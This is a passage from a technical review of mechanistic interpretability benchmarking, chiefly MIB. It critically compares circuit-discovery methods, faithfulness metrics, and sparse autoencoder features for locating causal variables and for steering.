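On CMD, exact patching did far worse than its approximations, probably because it measures each connection while the rest of the model runs normally, whereas the evaluation replaces everything outside the circuit at once. If two connections can each compensate for the other, both will look unimportant when patched alone. Integrated gradients over the inputs measure connections while the whole input is partly counterfactual, which is closer to the test conditions but still not a perfect match. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points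 out that patching the excluded connections moves the model off the path along which the method scored them, which adds errors that are hard to quantify.

On GPT-2, exact patching reached a CPR of 2.30 for IOI, above both integrated-gradients variants (1.85 and 1.82), so it can find connections that strongly promote the right answer. Its AUROC of 0.28 is well below chance, and reversing its ranking would give 0.72. The method may therefore have partly separated the true connections from the others but ranked them at the bottom, which could happen if many of them had negative effects. This evidence comes from only one small model, though.

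Attribution patching with average values also does better on AUROC than on CMD. It beats the counterfactual version on the known circuit, but has a worse CMD in all eleven combinations of model and task. MIB computes CMD by patching in counterfactual values, which favours methods that score connections the same way. Counterfactual patching may therefore owe part of its CMD lead to matching the test rather than finding the right circuit.

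The CPR and CMD columns must describe different circuits. For any single curve, CMD is at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 1.63 implies a CMD of at least 0.63. A method that scores 1.63 on CPR and 0.02 on CMD must therefore be using two series of circuits. Presumably one ranks connections by how much they help the right answer, and the other by the size of their effect in either direction. The two scores are evidence that a method can serve both goals, but not that any one circuit does.

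Mueller and colleagues also report that circuits built from connections beat circuits built from whole components, and that a mask-learning method called UGS performed well. The first finding depends on which score is used. By CPR, the best baseline for Llama on MCQA was integrated gradients applied to whole components. It scored 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the version that moves the inputs and scores connections.

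A result from outside MIB limits how far its ranking of methods generalises. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared integrated gradients with ACDC, an older method that removes connections one at a time, testing each by exact patching. On the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from integrated gradients kept only 2–15%. ACDC leaves out each connection it has already rejected, so it tests the next one under conditions more like those of the final circuit. This fits the explanation above that exact patching does badly on MIB because of the setting in which it measures effects.

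### The 2025 shared task and later results

BlackboxNLP, the workshop Mueller helps organise, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which Mueller co-authored.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a mask-learning method that started from attribution scores. Across the three required combinations of model and task, its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for integrated gradients over the inputs. Both had an average CMD of 0.03.

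Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues worked on how to choose connections once a method has scored them. Because a connection can help on some examples and hurt on others, they resampled the training data and dropped connections whose scores did not keep a consistent sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but for Llama on MCQA the CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.14 from integrated gradients over the inputs. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from input to output instead of single connections. Their CMD on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen.

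Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won, because the best method depended on which score was used. They did not compare running times, and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

The gains in CMD are also smaller than they appear in the organisers' table. The table's figures for the baseline, integrated gradients over the inputs, match those that Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test set, while the entries' figures come from the private set. For Qwen on MCQA, the table shows 0.08 for the baseline and 0.04 for the combined method. The baseline scored 0.05 on the private set, and with only 50 prompts a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance.

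The organisers kept the leaderboard open after the competition, and other researchers have since published results on MIB's tasks. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports state-of-the-art circuit localization after correcting for a problem with gradients in attention. When one attention score changes, the others compensate, so the gradient can vanish even for an influential score. Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. On Llama 3.1, relevance patching had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two.

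In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* compared its method with Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, on MIB's public test set. Matryoshka Attribution scored higher on CPR, mostly because its faithfulness rose above 1, but worse on CMD. A researcher choosing between them first has to decide whether it is good for a circuit to overshoot the full model's performance.

### Whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

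CPR and CMD both depend on faithfulness, so any fault in it affects both. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. The paper uses four tasks on pretrained models, including IOI on GPT-2 Small, and ten InterpBench models with known circuits.

They tested each circuit twice. On 100 validation prompts, they used KL divergence to measure its faithfulness, meaning how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model, except in the task of comparing years, where they counted valid answers. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness did worse on the second test.

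They first made rival circuits of equal size by swapping components in and out of known circuits, without using a search method. With values patched in from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of rivals on the pretrained-model tasks. They then ran four search methods 30 times each per task and compared the circuits each method produced. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the pretrained-model tasks, followed in brackets by the average loss on the second test in percentage points.

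| Search method | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Mask learning (Edge-SP) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and patching changes those signals. One circuit may be less disrupted by these changes than another without being a better account of the normal model. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both the original prompts and new ones, and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. In 96 cases, at least one of up to 50 attempts corrected the ranking on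 both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

The experiment gives good evidence that patching can distort a comparison, but the headline rates overstate the distortion. When the replacement values came from other prompts, which is closest to MIB's procedure, the average loss was only one or two points. Each circuit answered 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300. Some of the reversals are probably sampling noise. Others may occur because the two tests measure different things. A small shift in probability can flip a close answer, while a large shift elsewhere can leave the answer unchanged. Using zeros as the replacement values did more harm, with losses above 25 points on some tasks, but MIB does not use zeros.

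Agreement with the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit captures the right mechanism either, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, for example, the known circuit for one InterpBench task agreed with the model 97.8% of the time, while circuits of the same size found with integrated gradients agreed 100% of the time.

Geng and colleagues did not compute CPR or CMD. Their closest measure, the logit difference with values from other prompts, misranked 16.4% of pairs on the pretrained-model tasks. They also compared circuits from the same search method, which tend to be close in quality, whereas MIB compares different methods over a range of sizes. Their finding therefore casts little doubt on MIB's large gaps, such as 0.49 against 0.02, but serious doubt on rankings of methods that differ by 0.01. Mueller and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply.

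### What the scores leave out

MIB runs each circuit only on the task it came from, so it cannot show whether the circuit is specific to that task or whether the same parts matter from one example to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both in five models on six tasks, including versions of MIB's four. They used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each example, then combined the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples.

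When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, 88.6% of a typical example's circuit came from the shared set, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's. When the parts were single neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit came from the shared set. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

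Li and Subramani also compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, the method that did well on MIB's CMD. On a scale from 0 (no parts in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits from integrated gradients for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So changing the method affected the circuit more than changing the task did. The overlap between tasks may be real, since models could reuse general-purpose machinery, but in that case we learn little from a circuit about what is particular to its task.

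Averaging over prompts also hides the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counts 122 wrong answers by Llama on the 586 public test questions of the harder ARC set. CMD is meant to reward circuits that copy the model's failures too, but a good average score does not show whether a circuit reproduces those errors. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that benchmarks like MIB score where a circuit is, not explanations of what its parts do.

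The track also has no test of usefulness comparable to SHIFT, where people used a circuit to remove a bias. Li and Subramani's results suggest that such a test could change the ranking. Someone who edits an MLP block because it scores highly for one task may damage unrelated tasks that depend on the same block, though Li and Subramani did not try any edits. A fair test would edit each model at the places each method picks out, then measure the intended change and the harm to everything else.

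## Whether sparse autoencoder features isolate and control concepts

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what information they hold. MIB's causal variable track tests whether a method can find that information. A researcher proposes an algorithm the model might be following and picks one variable in it, and the method is scored on how well it can find that variable in a hidden vector. SAEs did poorly on this test, and later work has disputed how much that result counts against them.

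### Swapping the carry in two-digit addition

The proposed algorithm for addition is the one taught in school, which adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if they total 10 or more, then adds the tens digits and the carry. The variable to find is the carry.

The test, called an interchange intervention, makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the model. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with 17 + 25 as the original input and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. Only the first sum has a carry. In the algorithm, setting the carry to 0 changes the answer from 42 to 32. In the model, the researcher records the features that supposedly hold the carry during a run on 30 + 47, then writes those values into a run on 17 + 25. An output of 32 matches the algorithm. If the model still gives 42, the features did not control the carry, and if it gives 77, they held far more than the carry. Interchange intervention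 accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

Half of MIB's addition pairs are random. In about half of these random pairs, both sums have the same carry, so the swap should change nothing. The other half of MIB's pairs resemble 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which have the same tens digits and the same final digit in the answer, so only the carry differs. For these pairs, the swap should always change the answer, in this example from 92 to 82. An intervention with no effect would therefore score about 25%.

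### How DAS and learned masks compare

DAS looks for the variable by learning $k$ perpendicular directions in the hidden vector. If these form the columns of a matrix $Q$, the swap is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_b + QQ^\top(\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{h}_b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_b$ is the vector on the original (base) input and $\mathbf{h}_c$ the vector on the counterfactual one. Along the chosen directions the new vector takes its counterfactual values, and everywhere else it stays as it was. Training adjusts the directions until the model's output after the swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible.

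A learned mask gives each existing feature, such as a neuron or SAE feature, a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1 and sets the feature to $(1-m_j)f_j(b) + m_jf_j(c)$. Training uses the same target as DAS, derived from the algorithm, and pushes each weight towards 0 (keep $f_j(b)$) or 1 (swap in $f_j(c)$). Unlike DAS, the mask can't reshape the features themselves.

For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter. Suppose the original question has options A to D and the right answer is D, while the counterfactual has options P, Q, R and S and the right answer is Q. Replacing the original position with the counterfactual one should give B, the second option in the original, while replacing the answer letter should give Q.

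The table shows the published results for Gemma-2 2B, as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The multiple-choice questions come from the easy ARC set.

| Method | Answer | Position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 56 (69) |
| Mask over neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 42 (56) |
| Mask over principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 39 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 42 (56) |
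| Whole vector swapped | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 27 (34) |

SAE features did no better than neurons on the carry and clearly worse on the other two variables. In Llama-3.1, SAE features also scored lower than neurons on the answer, 74 to 85. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS led, given its extra supervision. They take the strong results for neurons as a sign that the vector's own dimensions can be useful units.

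The position column is a better test than the answer column of whether a method isolates a variable. Swapping the whole vector scores 100 for the answer in the best layer, because copying everything also copies the answer. DAS could also copy much more than the answer, since its directions for the answer covered half of the residual stream. For the position, it had only 16 directions and still beat the next-best method by 12 points.

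SAEs were also at a disadvantage because even when MIB swaps every SAE feature, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct keeps its original value, whereas a mask over neurons can swap the whole vector. This may explain part of the gap, but it is a real weakness of SAEs if the unreconstructed part contains information about the variable.

No method found the carry reliably. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture. The first explanation fits *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), in which Yaniv Nikankin, Mueller and others argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". The Gemma-2 figures for the carry are also uncertain, because Arad and colleagues give different ones in the shared-task report (31 for DAS, 33 for neurons and 32 for SAE features).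 Whether DAS leads on this variable depends on which set is right.

On their project page, Mueller and colleagues note one exception to the poor results of SAEs. It comes from RAVEL, a dataset that tests whether a method can separate facts about a city, such as its continent, country and language. In Gemma-2, SAE features did slightly better than neurons on the continent. In figures published by Arad and colleagues, SAE features scored 72 to the neurons' 71 in the best layer, but 64 to the neurons' 66 on average.

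### Non-linear featurizers in the shared task

Lea Hirlimann and colleagues were the only team to enter this track of the 2025 shared task. They submitted two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions, which can bend and combine directions. One passes the features through a single squashing function, and the other also adds a small neural network during training. Both beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on RAVEL with Llama-3.1, but the gains on MCQA were at most 4 points. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53 and ordinary DAS scored 54.

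Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough featurizer can find almost any variable, including one that the model does not use. Probes have the same problem. The results are slightly reassuring, because the more flexible version did about as well as the simpler one, and the simpler one did not produce a carry variable. But the team did not submit the more flexible version for the carry, where the problem would have been easiest to see. Training both on a network with random weights would be a more direct check, because any variable found there would have to come from the featurizer.

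### What steering one concept does to the others

MIB tests one variable at a time, so a feature can pass even if it also changes something nobody measured. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several concepts together. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

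They trained several types of SAE on the hidden vectors of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared them with probes. The probes tracked the labels best unless two concepts almost always occurred together, so the authors recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concept to look for. Results varied a good deal between types of SAE. Some of the best came from SSAEs, which learn from the differences between pairs of sentences instead of single sentences.

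Most SAE features predicted only one concept. Each concept was spread over several features, and a probe's accuracy generally levelled off once it used about ten of them. Based on these results, the authors expected that steering might fail to change the intended concept, but they did not expect it to change other concepts.

They then steered the feature that correlated best with each concept, setting it to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. (If a concept has probability $p$, its log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.) Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in concept $j$ when they steered the feature for concept $i$. The two scores are

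$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i}|S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i}|S_{ji}|}.$$

Selectivity is high when a feature moves its own concept much more than the others. Independence is high when a concept responds mainly to its own feature. Both measures treat each value of a concept, such as "past" or "science", separately and leave out rival values of the same concept, because steering towards science necessarily steers away from news. If steering the positive-sentiment feature changes positive sentiment by 2 and the unrelated values by 4 in total, its selectivity is 0.5.

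The table gives average scores when the paired concepts were weakly correlated (0.1), with the highest score for any concept in brackets. ReLU SAEs are the classic design, and Top-K SAEs keep a fixed number of features active.

| SAE type | Pythia: independence | Selectivity | Gemma: independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
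| Top-K | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| SSAE | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The individual side effects are smaller, because the total covers many unrelated values. If there are eight, each moves about half as much as the target on average. The total also counts a single shift in tense twice, since "past" goes up as "present" goes down. Still, half the intended effect is a large side effect for a feature that seemed to stand for one concept.

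One possible cause is that the features interfere with one another inside the model. To check, the authors steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_i(\text{both features}) \approx \Delta_i(\text{feature } i) + \Delta_i(\text{feature } j),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of concept $i$. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE type in the table. So the features barely interact, yet each one affects several concepts by itself. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot show that two mechanisms are independent just by showing that their features or circuits don't interact. They have to change one and see what happens to the output.

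The additive result is also encouraging for anyone who wants to use steering. Side effects that add up are predictable, so in principle someone could measure and cancel them by steering other features in the opposite direction, though the paper does not test this.

These experiments covered four simple, non-continuous concepts in artificial sentences and two fairly small models. The authors acknowledge that the sentences are much narrower than the text SAEs normally train on. They think controlled studies like theirs can help explain why and when steering fails, while large benchmarks such as MIB and the steering benchmark AxBench show how often it fails in practice.

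### The case for SAEs

The features in that experiment were those that best detected each concept in the input. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, found that such features rarely control the concept in the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering with SAEs worked two to three times better and became competitive with supervised methods. Some of the poor steering results for SAEs may therefore come from choosing the wrong features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* also tested features chosen by their gradients, but the scores above are for features chosen by correlation.

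Feature selection can't explain the MIB results in the same way, because MIB's masks already choose SAE features by how swapping them changes the output. Neurons chosen the same way did as well or better. However, steering only has to push the output towards a concept, whereas MIB's interchange interventions have to replace one exact value with another and leave everything else unchanged.

The strongest argument for SAEs is still that researchers don't have to name a concept in advance to use them. MIB gives every method the variable to look for, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the situation where SAEs would be most useful. Mueller and colleagues also found that ready-made SAEs, trained on large collections of ordinary text, identified the four concepts about as well as the best SAEs trained on the artificial sentences, so researchers may be able to reuse one SAE for many investigations.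 But testing how well SAEs discover concepts would require a way to score concepts that nobody had listed beforehand, and MIB doesn't have one.

### Two tests from 2026

Supporters of SAEs can also reply that better SAEs would score higher, since MIB tested only one published collection for each model. Checking this requires a way to tell which SAEs are better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found serious faults in two scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Both scores build on ideas from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the paper that introduced SHIFT.

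Spurious correlation removal automates SHIFT. It removes the SAE features most associated with an unwanted cue and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

Chanin tested both scores on synthetic data built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to calculate how well an SAE had recovered them. At the standard setting, which removes ten features, the bias-removal score had a correlation of 0.65 with one measure of true quality, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. The second score had almost no correlation with true quality at the standard setting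 (−0.03). On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when 500 features were removed, as if training made the SAE worse.

This shows that the amount of bias removed is a poor measure of an SAE's overall quality, but it does not overturn the original SHIFT result, in which people read the features and decided which to remove. The most reliable score in the audit was a probing test that uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the older version. Even that test had trouble separating similar SAEs, so a researcher who wants to rerun MIB with better SAEs has no dependable way to pick them.

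The other 2026 test concerns sparsity, the original reason for preferring SAE features to neurons. Arora and colleagues found that on the agreement task, circuits made from neurons inside the MLP can be as small as those made from SAE features. The neurons in MIB's variable track are instead dimensions of the residual stream, so the two results support each other only loosely. Arora and colleagues report that their finding also holds without matched pairs of sentences, which matters because real text rarely comes in such pairs. They also traced how Llama 3.1 names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate step, the state, and steering them changed the answer. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so an SAE is now worth training only if it is easier to interpret or finds something new.

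### Following concepts through a text

In *Time- and Context-Aware Interpretability*, a talk at the University of Massachusetts, Mueller also argues that most of these methods assume a model's mechanisms are fixed, although a reader or a model takes in language word by word and may have to revise an interpretation. In the garden-path sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", for example, "raced" looks like the main verb until "fell" arrives, so the right description of the sentence changes partway through.

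In the talk, Mueller proposes circuits that record where in the text information moves, and Temporal Sparse Autoencoders, which don't assume that features behave the same way throughout a text. He says researchers can use these autoencoders to trace how concepts grow in number and complexity as the context gets longer.

Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Mueller and others provide some evidence for this view in *Priors in Time* (2025). They argue that ordinary SAEs implicitly treat the concepts at each word as independent of those at earlier words, even though hidden vectors depend heavily on context. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden vector into a part that can be predicted from earlier words and a part that is new. In their tests, it parsed garden-path sentences correctly and found the boundaries between events in a story, while existing SAEs had trouble with both.

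MIB's results include a small example of such movement. In Gemma-2, information about the right option's position first appears at that option's letter, then moves to the last word of the prompt in the middle layers. MIB lets a submission choose which word to intervene on for each prompt, but someone has to specify where to look. A method that followed the information automatically would remove that step, and MIB could then test whether it finds the position as accurately as DAS does.
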